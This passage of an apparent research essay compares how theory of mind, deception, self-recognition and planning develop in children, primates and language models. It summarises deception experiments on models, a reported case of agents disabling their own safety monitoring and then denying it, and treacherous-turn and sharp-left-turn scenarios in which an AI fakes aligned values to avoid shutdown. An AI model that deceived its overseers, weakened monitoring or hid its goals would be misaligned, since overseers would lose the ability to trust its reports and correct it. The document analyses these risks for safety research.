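| Claude Opus 5.5 | 70 | 33 | 43 | 16 | 22 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73 | 35 | 41 | 17 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60 | 49 | 33 | 15 | 14 |

With extended reasoning, the four models averaged 61% on four-person questions and 58% on five-person questions. People scored about 9% on both kinds combined, though they could not reread the stories. The models' low scores therefore do not show that they are worse than people on these questions.

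### Deception in stories and games

In *Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models*, Hagendorff (2023) tested ten models on false beliefs and deception. In one deception task, a burglar asks which room contains an expensive object. The model has to say whether it would point to that room or to one with a cheap object. In a harder version, a friend warns that the burglar expects a trick. The burglar will go to whichever room the model does not point to, so the model can mislead him only by pointing to the room with the expensive object.

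The table averages the results of two such tasks, each with 240 questions.

| Test | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting where a deceived person will look | 91% | 98% |
| Predicting where a person who knows about the trick will look | 90% | 97% |
| Misleading a burglar who expects no trick | 94% | 99% |
| Misleading a burglar who expects a trick | 5% | 37% |

Guessing would have produced about 50% in the last test, so ChatGPT was not guessing. Its scores fit the simple rule of naming the wrong place whenever a burglar asks, which gives a perfect score against the unsuspecting burglar and zero against the suspicious one. Success against the unsuspecting burglar is therefore poor evidence that a model works out what the burglar will believe. Similarly, a 3-year-old who misleads an opponent with a picture may have learned only where opponents go.

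ChatGPT could predict where a suspicious person would look, but it did not use that prediction to choose what to tell a burglar. This one-way dissociation may have arisen because the deception test takes an extra step. When Hagendorff told the models to think step by step about everyone's beliefs, GPT-4's score rose from 37% to 71%, while ChatGPT's hardly changed.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) points out that these prompts supply both the goal and everything the other person knows. They test whether a model can find a misleading action when the task calls for one, not whether it would form the aim of deceiving anyone. Hagendorff also tried versions with no burglar and no reason to mislead, and the two models chose the misleading answer in 17% of cases. When he added a passage about rivals and self-interest, GPT-4's rate rose from under 1% to 60% in one task and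 from 23% to 91% in the other. The model's abilities had not changed, so how often a model deceives does not measure its ability to deceive.

More recent experiments give models the chance to deceive without telling them to. In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, models could send each other messages before choosing moves in games like the prisoner's dilemma. Every model misrepresented its moves in at least some conditions, usually more often when doing so would benefit it. Models that were better at reasoning tended to misrepresent their moves more often.

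False statements also occur in ordinary use. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026) reports two cases in which OpenAI's agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the behaviour might be benign over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation. A false denial alone does not show an attempt to mislead, whether it comes from an AI agent or from a toddler who denies peeking.

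### Recognising one's own text and situation

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) showed a model two summaries of a news article, one its own and the other by a person or a different model, and asked which it had written. GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did worse, and Llama 2 could reliably distinguish its summaries only from those written by people.

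The results depend heavily on the format of the question. Llama 2 reversed its choice in 89% of cases when the researchers swapped the order of the summaries, so they averaged the results of both orders. When they showed GPT-4 one summary at a time, it hardly ever identified a text as its own, even when it had written the text. Panickssery and colleagues also cite a 2023 experiment with short fables in which GPT-3.5 did better than GPT-4, which scored below chance.

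Newer models are not consistently better at identifying their own writing. *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) asked ten models which model had written a text. Only four ever named themselves as the author, and accuracy was rarely above chance. The models tended to attribute texts to GPT or Claude models.

A model might also identify its own text correctly just because it has learned which style of writing goes with the answer "mine". Panickssery and colleagues use "self" only to mean that the model judging the text also wrote it, and they do not claim that the model has any idea of itself.

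Laine, Chughtai and colleagues (2024) tested a wider range of self-knowledge in *Me, Myself, and AI*, using more than 13,000 questions in seven categories. According to *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025), these include recognising self-generated text, reporting facts about training and identifying the setting in which the model is running. All 16 models scored above chance, but even the best, Claude 3 Opus, was far below a human comparison score on some tasks. A single total can hide large differences between these abilities, because a model could learn its own name and developer from training text without being able to recognise its own writing.

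### Planning with blocks and parcels

GPT-4 failed most of the Blocksworld tests in *PlanBench* (2022), which introduced a widely used set of planning problems. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), by Valmeekam and colleagues, reports that Llama 3.1 405B, the best ordinary language model at the time, solved 62.5% of the standard problems. The model did very badly when the researchers disguised the same problems by replacing familiar words such as "block" and "stack". Because the rules were unchanged, they concluded that the model was mostly retrieving solutions like those in its training text.

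OpenAI trained o1 to reason at length before answering, and it did much better. According to *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), it solved 97.8% of 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks and solutions of up to 16 steps. An early version, o1-preview, also solved 94% of problems about delivering parcels, but only 52% of the disguised ones. This drop suggests that the familiar wording had helped a lot, but it does not prove that the model was relying on memory, because disguise probably makes planning harder for people too.

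These limits had begun to ease a year later. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, found that GPT-5 solved about as many standard problems as LAMA, an established planning program. Disguising the problems still lowered the scores of every language model they tested, but by less than in earlier research.

### Which ability came first

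We assume here that a model has an ability once it scores at least 70% on a test. The table shows the first model to reach that score in the experiments above.

| Ability | Test | First model to reach 70% |
|---|---|---|
| False-belief understanding | Original stories and scoring | GPT-3, January 2022 version (70%) |
| False-belief understanding | Revised tasks, all 16 answers required | GPT-4, 2023 (75%) |
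| Deception | Burglar who expects no trick | ChatGPT, 2023 (94%) |
| Deception | Burglar who expects a trick | GPT-4, 2023, with step-by-step reasoning (71%) |
| Self-recognition | Choosing its own summary from two | GPT-4, 2023 (73.5%) |
| Planning | Blocksworld, up to five blocks | o1, 2024 (98%) |
| Planning | Disguised parcel deliveries | None in 2024 (52% for o1-preview) |

False-belief understanding appeared before deception on the original belief stories, but after the simpler kind of deception on Kosinski's revised tasks, because the GPT-3.5 model behind ChatGPT solved only 20% of the revised tasks. If the passing threshold were 80%, GPT-4 would fail both the revised belief tasks and the self-recognition test.

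A fixed percentage is also not equally demanding on every test. If guessing gives a proportion *c* of correct answers and the model scores *p*, its success beyond guessing is

(*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*).

Corrected for chance, GPT-4's self-recognition score of 73.5% becomes (0.735 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 47%. The correction barely changes a Blocksworld score, because a random list of moves almost never solves the problem.

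Planning came last on both versions of the tests, but this too may partly reflect the scoring. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time, independently of the others, completes only 60% of ten-step plans (0.95^10). At 99% per step, it completes 90%. A small improvement in single steps can therefore look like a new ability. Models also did much better on the harder planning and deception tests when they could reason before answering, so progress on both may have come partly from this one change.

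A new generation of models usually differs from the last in size, training text and method all at once, which further weakens comparisons between models. Some studies avoid this problem by testing copies of the same model saved at many points during its training. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 50 such copies for each size of OLMo 2, a family of models whose saved copies are public. Scores on true-belief and false-belief stories moved apart during training, with small models scoring lower on false beliefs and larger ones on true beliefs.

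*Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports a different pattern for the version of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Averaged over its training, this model answered 64% of true-belief questions correctly but only 49% of false-belief questions. Pythia 12B, an older model of similar size, also scored 64% on true beliefs but only 34% on false beliefs. Guessing would score about 50%, so Pythia tended to choose the object's real location, as young 3-year-olds do. Pythia was trained on about 300 billion words and word fragments and OLMo 2 on 5 trillion, which may explain part of the difference.

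Even within one family of models, whether questions about true or false beliefs become easy first depends on the stories and scoring. Neither study tracked deception, self-recognition and planning alongside belief, so they cannot show which of the four abilities appears first during training.

### Scores that rise together

Hagendorff found correlations of .61 and .67 between models' scores on false-belief tests and on matching tests of simple deception. With only ten models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0 to .9. Many of the models also belonged to the GPT family, so they were not ten independent cases.

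Analyses of more models have found strong links between many kinds of test. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, examined 591 models on 12 tests. They found a *general factor*, a single underlying score that partly predicts how well a model does on every test, and a narrower factor for knowledge and reading. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws*, found that three combined scores accounted for about 97% of the variation between models on standard tests, with one accounting for most of it. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, got less unified results from 29 models and 27 tasks, which suggested separate factors for reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling.

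These tests mostly cover knowledge, language, mathematics, reasoning and programming, so the analyses do not directly compare the four abilities. Based on the analyses, though, a new model that scores well on these tests is likely to do well on belief stories or planning problems too.

A general factor does not show that a model uses the same mechanism for every test. Developers improve many abilities at once by using larger networks and more training text. Pooling GPT-2 with GPT-4 is like pooling 2-year-olds with 10-year-olds without controlling for age. For models, researchers could control for general capability with the formula

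*r*(AB·g) = [*r*(AB) − *r*(Ag)*r*(Bg)] / √{[1 − *r*(Ag)²][1 − *r*(Bg)²]},

where A and B are the two abilities and g is general capability. If false-belief understanding and deception each correlated at .8 with general capability, Hagendorff's correlation of .67 would shrink to .08.

Nor does a general factor mean that abilities arrive together. Suppose that general capability *g* alone determines a model's scores on two tests, and that the share of correct answers is

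1 / [1 + e^(−2(*g* − *t*))],

where *t* is the test's difficulty. Let *t* be 3 for a belief story and 6 for a planning problem. Both scores always rise with *g*, so the two tests rank every set of models identically. Yet a model with a *g* of 4.5 scores 95% on the belief story and 5% on the planning problem. Someone testing only that model would find a large gap between abilities that are perfectly correlated across models.

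The same problem affects Kosinski's finding that scores on belief tasks about mislabelled containers and about moved objects correlated at .98 across 11 models. He took this as a sign of one underlying ability, but many of the models solved no tasks of either kind and GPT-4 was far ahead on both, which would produce a high correlation between almost any two tests. Despite the correlation, GPT-4 solved 90% of the container tasks and only 60% of the moved-object tasks.

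### Changing one ability in a single model

Researchers can train a model further or alter parts of its network, then check which abilities change. This gives better evidence than a correlation because it compares a model with an almost identical copy of itself.

Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, using examples from 500 articles. Accuracy rose above 90%, so the summaries already contained enough clues for the models to learn to recognise them. As self-recognition rose, so did the models' tendency to rate their own summaries above others. The researchers also trained copies of the models on unrelated tasks, such as judging a text's length, and found the same relationship between self-recognition and self-preference. They did not test whether the training changed theory of mind, deception or planning.

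Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, studied the *attention heads* of Qwen2.5-14B, a model that anyone can download. Attention heads are small components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. The researchers wrote pairs of stories that differed in one respect, such as whether Alice saw a food truck move. They then copied the output of one head from the first story into the second and measured how much the model's answer changed.

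One group of attention heads mainly registered whether Alice's belief still matched reality. A later group mainly retrieved the answer, either the old location or the new one. Adding the effects of changing each group separately predicted the effects of changing both almost perfectly (*r* = .98). The researchers found a similar division in a second model, Gemma 2 27B.

Many of the heads that registered an outdated belief also mattered for questions about what an old photograph showed, or whether a copied list in a computer program still had its original values. Sahin and colleagues measured the typical change in these heads' output when a photograph became outdated, then added it to stories about beliefs. This shifted the answers slightly more than adding the change measured from beliefs. The change from beliefs had 68% of the full effect on questions about photographs and 36% on questions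 about code.

Altering the parts of the network that matter for false beliefs also altered answers that involved no minds, so the change was not selective. This fits the idea that understanding beliefs can rest on a more general ability to notice that a representation no longer matches reality. Some psychologists have proposed this ability as a shared basis for theory of mind and foresight. But the stories were short and very similar, and the researchers note that other parts of the network might still be specific to beliefs. The researchers did not test planning, deception or self-recognition.

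Researchers could combine the two methods to test the four abilities against each other. They could train separate copies of one model on self-recognition, deception, belief stories or planning, and test every copy on all four before and after training. Copies trained on an unrelated task would show how much scores change from further training alone. The result would be a double dissociation if training on deception raised scores on new belief stories but left planning and self-recognition unchanged, and training on planning did the reverse.

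## Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

Researchers have rarely tested the same AI models on all four abilities, so evidence from children and other primates might help to predict whether the abilities could arrive separately in AI. The argument has four steps:

1. In children and other primates, some of these abilities appear without others.
2. This happens because the abilities have partly different requirements.
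3. AI systems face similar requirements.
4. The abilities may therefore arrive separately in AI systems.

The evidence for the first two steps is reasonable. The third step is often wrong because much of what delays a child does not delay a computer program.

### What holds children and primates back

Rhesus macaques take account of what others see but do not recognise themselves in a mirror without training, and some autistic children pass the delayed video test of self-recognition but fail false-belief tests. Few individuals or species clearly show the opposite patterns, so these cases do not establish that the abilities are independent. But the argument only requires that an individual can have one of the abilities well before another, and the cases do suggest this.

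To explain such a gap, psychologists have to find out what the child or animal lacked. Deaf children who learn to sign late seem to lack conversations about what people think. The 3-year-olds who could mislead an opponent with a picture, but not by pointing, seem to have lacked inhibitory control.

Psychologists distinguish *competence*, what someone knows or could do in principle, from *performance*, what they do on a particular occasion. Conversation seems to improve children's competence with beliefs, whereas weak inhibitory control only impaired the 3-year-olds' performance. An AI system may also have to learn about beliefs, but it doesn't have a habit of pointing that it must override.

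### How training a model differs from raising a child

Children pass many of the tests later because their inhibition and memory are weak. A language model has the whole text of a short story available when it answers, so it needs much less memory than a child does. Models do tend to give the answer that usually follows similar text, which is something like a strong habit. Developers can weaken this habit by letting a model write out its reasoning before it answers, whereas a child's executive function takes years to improve. GPT-4 became much better at misleading a suspicious burglar when it reasoned this way, and o1's planning depended on it.

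This difference could make abilities appear at the same time in AI even if they have separate requirements. For example, keeping up a lie might require understanding beliefs, planning might require comparing possible moves, and both might require keeping track of several steps. A model that understands beliefs and can compare moves, but loses track after two steps, would fail tests of both abilities. If its developers then gave it somewhere to write notes, it might start passing both at once.

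Language models also learn about minds from a very different source, human writing. In *Bridging the Data Gap Between Children and Large Language Models*, the psychologist Michael Frank (2023) estimated that models receive 10,000 to 100,000 times as much language as a child. That writing contains lies, mistaken beliefs and plans, often with an explanation of what each person was thinking. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* suggests that training on so much of it plausibly gives models many human-like concepts early on. A model is therefore unlikely to lack what the late-signing children lacked.

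A model can learn much less about itself from the same text. Nobody can describe a model's style before the model exists, and older text may describe other models instead. This could help explain why models are poor at recognising their own writing although they do well on belief stories. Children can learn about themselves directly from a mirror, because the image moves whenever they do. The fact that children usually recognise themselves before they understand false beliefs therefore gives little reason to expect the same order in AI.

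Another difference is that a single training process improves many of a model's skills at once. This is a reason to expect the abilities to advance together, but they may not. *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes knowing the rules and patterns of a language from using it to reason or to understand people. In human adults, these depend on different brain networks, and some people with severe language loss after a stroke can still do arithmetic and work out what others are thinking. Mahowald and colleagues found that models had mastered the rules and patterns but were much less consistent at reasoning and understanding people. The same training process had therefore produced uneven abilities, though later models have closed some of the gap.

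Children also share a biological timetable, which models lack. Most toddlers in the United States recognise themselves at about the same age because they have similar brains and broadly similar upbringings. Developers can change the order in which a model acquires skills by choosing different text, using more computing power or adding training on one kind of task. If one company trains a model intensively on planning and another trains a model on conversation, the two models may acquire planning and theory of mind in opposite orders, so a finding about one family of models may not hold for the next.

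Finally, how often a child or model lies depends on inclination as well as ability. Parents teach children to be honest, and developers train many models to be honest too. A child who confesses to peeking may be unable to lie or unwilling to, and so may a model that admits a mistake. Researchers can separate these explanations more easily with a model. They can test a copy from before its honesty training, but they can't test how a 5-year-old would behave if her parents hadn't taught her to be honest. They can also tell a model to deceive or offer it different incentives. Hagendorff changed the incentives by adding a passage about rivals, and GPT-4's deception rate rose sharply.

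### When a model passes or fails a child's test

Psychologists designed the Maxi story for children, and they know roughly which skills it requires besides theory of mind. A model may fail because it lacks one of those other skills, or pass in a way that no child could.

In *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons*, Chaz Firestone (2020) argues that researchers should give people and machines the same constraints before they infer a difference in ability. For example, image-recognition programs sometimes label a meaningless pattern as a familiar object, which people seem not to do. But the programs have to choose from a fixed list of labels, while a person can say that the picture looks like nothing. People often picked the program's label when researchers made them choose from a list too, so the apparent difference in perception came partly from the forced choice.

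The same problem affects the five-person belief questions, where a fair comparison would let people reread the story as the models could.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner warns in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* about *anthropofabulation*, his term for the bias of judging animals and machines against an exaggerated picture of human ability. The altered belief stories are a good example, since people often get such stories wrong too.

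Researchers can also make the opposite mistake of crediting a model with too much. Henry Shevlin and Marta Halina (2019), in *Apply Rich Psychological Terms in AI with Care*, argue that terms such as "theory of mind" carry assumptions from human psychology. Someone who reads that a model has a theory of mind may assume that it can also mislead people, because an adult with a theory of mind can. That reader would be taking for granted that the abilities occur together, which is still in dispute.

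As a remedy, Frank's *Baby Steps in Evaluating the Capacities of Large Language Models* (2023) suggests borrowing methods from developmental psychology. Psychologists cannot simply ask a baby what it knows, so they use new materials, simpler versions of a task and control conditions that rule out other ways of succeeding. These methods suit models for the same reason, but they need some adaptation. For example, testers have to check whether a story was in the model's training text, where a psychologist would check whether a child remembers where the chocolate was.

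### Lessons that do not depend on biology

Children and primates show that the four abilities do not have to develop together. The abilities could therefore develop separately in AI too, but the comparison does not show how likely this is or which ability would come first.

Researchers can use the same logic to test whether one ability requires another in any mind. If even one model reliably failed false-belief tests but could keep up a lie, that would show that an AI can do so without understanding false beliefs. Researchers would have to test models on new stories and new kinds of lies, because a model might have memorized a particular lie.

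Models are easier to test repeatedly than children. Researchers can ask a model the same question a thousand times, without it remembering earlier attempts, and measure how often it lies. This would remove much of the unreliability that affects the peeking test. But the results would still be evidence about only one model, just as a thousand trials with Santino would have been evidence about only one chimpanzee.

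### Would clumsy deception come first?

The order in which abilities develop matters for a danger that the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in *Superintelligence* (2014). In what he calls a *treacherous turn*, an AI system cooperates while it is weak, then pursues its own goals once it is too strong for people to stop.

Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, divide this process into three stages. At first, the system can do only simple tasks that people want done, so the slight difference between its values and theirs doesn't matter. As it becomes more intelligent, it realises that its values differ from people's, that people would reprogram it or shut it down if it acted on its own values, and that it can pretend to share theirs. In the final stage, it takes control.

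A system that pretends successfully needs theory of mind, deception and planning, as well as knowledge of its own situation, which goes beyond recognising its own writing. If one of these were missing, it might give itself away:

| What the system lacks | How it might give itself away |
|---|---|
| Theory of mind | It tells lies that contradict what its overseers already know |
| Skill at deception | It misbehaves openly or admits what it has done |
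| Knowledge of its own situation | It misbehaves in a test because it does not realise it is a test |
| Planning | It misbehaves for a small gain instead of waiting for a larger one |

If the abilities arrive separately, people may get a warning. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel expects something like this. In *Superintelligence*, a review with the same title as Bostrom's book, Goertzel (2015) accepts that a treacherous turn is possible but sees no reason to think it especially likely. He suggests experimenting with AI systems less intelligent than people to find out when it happens.

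In *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems*, an essay for the technology think tank IEET, Goertzel argues that adopting human values will be easier for a system with limited computing resources than faking them, because "maintaining a web of lies rapidly gets very complicated". He applies this to children as well as AI, and concludes that it makes sense to teach AI systems human values through experience while they are still developing.

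Baum and colleagues named Goertzel's view the *sordid stumble*. They define it as the claim that an AI system without the values people want will reveal that it lacks them before it can deceive people about it. They add that the outcome also depends on the people involved, who may miss a clumsy deception if they aren't checking or catch a skilled one if they check carefully.

Goertzel's argument seems weaker for language models than for the systems he had in mind. He assumes that a system will probably do something people dislike before it learns that they dislike it. But a language model is trained on text about what people disapprove of, and how others have hidden such behavior, before anyone lets it act. He also assumes that the system has little computing power to spare. That may have been reasonable in 2015, but developers now give models extra computing time to reason about difficult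 problems.

Armstrong and a co-author raise a different objection, that a system could mislead people from the start without passing through a stage of clumsy lies. They imagine a company that trains a program to choose news stories, rewarding it whenever readers label a story "unbiased". The program might discover that if it shows a reader one obviously biased story among 20 others, the reader will call the other 20 unbiased. It could then learn which stories work on which people, and eventually how to change their opinions so that they approve of more stories.

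This program would resemble an animal that learns a deceptive tactic by trial and error. It would not need to understand beliefs, so its deception could become effective long before it had a theory of mind. Readers would label its early failures "biased" stories, without recognising them as failed attempts to mislead. But the objection does not show that such manipulation would be hard to discover. A commenter on the article suggests putting the program in a simulated world where developers can see whether it manipulates the simulated people. It probably would, unless it could detect that the world was a test.

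### Abilities that advance together

A warning is also less likely if an AI system's abilities improve together and quickly. *Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, points out that many tasks reward greater general capability, while few reward having exactly the same goals as a human. The more this is true, the less likely a warning becomes.

In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares (2022) bases his argument on what he calls a *sharp left turn*. He expects that an AI system will at some point start to do well in areas far outside its training, such as physics, biological engineering and psychology, but that its good behaviour will not carry over to them.

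His reason is that very different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. A system that learns these lessons gets better at everything, just as someone who learns arithmetic can count both apples and money. Soares thinks nothing comparable leads a system to adopt the goals its developers intended. For example, developers might train a system to let certain characters remove it from video games, and conclude that it will let people shut it down. Once the system became more capable, it might realize that being shut down would prevent it from achieving its goals, and try to deceive its developers.

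If Soares is right, theory of mind, deception and planning could all become dangerous within a short time. Developers would then have little chance to see a system that tried to deceive them but was bad at it. But his argument depends on a dissociation too, because he expects abilities to generalise without the intended goals. He notes that a model's good answers to moral questions are weak evidence of what it will do. He gives the example of chimpanzees, which follow human cues better than squirrels do but would be no more likely than squirrels to give up their hunger if they became intelligent enough to understand evolution.

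Soares bases much of this argument on the evolution of humans from apes. Natural selection never favoured skill at rocket engineering, but humans still reached the Moon using abilities that had evolved for other purposes. The experiments with children and apes fit this argument only partly. Children seem to surpass chimpanzees in social skills before they do in physical ones, which suggests that much of what humans later achieve comes from learning from other people rather than from every ability improving at once.

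The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano doubts that we can learn much about AI from the step from chimpanzees to humans. In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), he argues that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technology, science or the ability to build up a culture, so a few simple changes might have made their descendants much better at all three. AI developers, by contrast, are always trying to make their systems more useful, so they should find such improvements earlier and make steadier progress.

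Richard Ngo examines both parts of this argument in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He gives a 50% chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at building up a culture, and a 30% chance that people will keep pursuing every simple but powerful improvement to AI. If these were independent, the chance of both would be 15%, though Ngo stresses that his numbers are rough.

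He also describes how a gradual improvement could have a sudden effect. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, the average length of the chain before someone gets it wrong is

1 / (1 − *p*).

If each learner copies with 90% accuracy, a chain of learners is ten long on average. At 95% it is 20, and at 99% it is 100. A slightly better memory could therefore make culture much more useful, and a species that could not build on its ancestors' discoveries might soon start to. Similarly, a small improvement in an AI system's accuracy on single steps could let it carry out much longer plans and sustain more elaborate lies.

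*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, by Quintin Pope, argues that the human leap in ability happened for reasons specific to evolution. Most of what an animal learned died with it, until humans became able to pass on large amounts of knowledge. Developers already train language models on much of what people have written, so AI may not have the same leap ahead of it. This is a good reason not to treat human evolution as a forecast for AI, but it does not rule out a sudden advance from another cause, such as a better way of reasoning.

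*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review by Steven Byrnes, traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much an AI system acts on its own and how closely people supervise it. Frequent corrections from people should help a system's good behaviour keep up with its abilities, but a system that learns by itself for long periods gets fewer of them.

Christiano accepts that features nobody is trying to improve can change rapidly, even when progress on the intended goal is steady. Developers try hard to improve planning, because customers want agents that can finish long tasks, but few try to make models better at deceiving people. Planning may therefore improve steadily while deception improves in jumps. The two abilities would then arrive separately, but people might get little warning of deception, the dangerous one.

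### What children's leaky lies suggest about AI

Most children who lie still give themselves away years after the age when some children first deny peeking. This supports Goertzel's view that a convincing lie is harder to tell than a simple one.

But the adults in these experiments caught the lies because they had a video recording and asked a question that only a child who had peeked could answer. Without these, a 3-year-old's false "no" sounds much like a true one. Overseers would similarly need records of an AI system's actions that do not depend on its own account, and follow-up questions whose answers they can check.

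Deception can also take the form of concealment. Chimpanzees and 3-year-olds both take advantage of what others cannot see, though neither group reliably passes tests of false belief. An AI system that misbehaved only where it had no reason to expect monitoring would need little more than this ability. So the evidence from children and apes supports an early stage of clumsy lying better than one of clumsy concealment.

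The clumsy stage might also be too short for anyone to notice. Children take several years to go from simple denials to consistent lies, and their parents are there throughout. A model could make the same progress in a few weeks of training, between two rounds of testing. Developers would be more likely to see this stage if they saved copies of the model at many points during training and tested each one.

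The value of a deception test also depends on what developers do with the systems it catches. Suppose a company trains 100 systems, 20 of which deceive people, and its test catches three-quarters of the deceivers, about the share of liars who named the toy in Evans and Lee's experiment. If the company discards the 15 it catches, only 5 of the remaining 85 are deceptive, about 6%, down from 20%, but all five can pass the test. If the company instead retrains the 15 until they pass, some may become honest and others may just learn to avoid leakage. Armstrong and his co-author warn that it would be disastrous to keep adjusting a system until it no longer set off the alarm.

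People have caught AI systems telling false stories, such as the OpenAI agent that denied weakening the company's monitoring. These cases don't confirm Goertzel's prediction that clumsy deception would come first, because people would see only the failures even if many other deceptions had succeeded. To measure how often a model deceives successfully, researchers need tests in which they know the truth in advance, as they do when a camera films a child alone with a toy.
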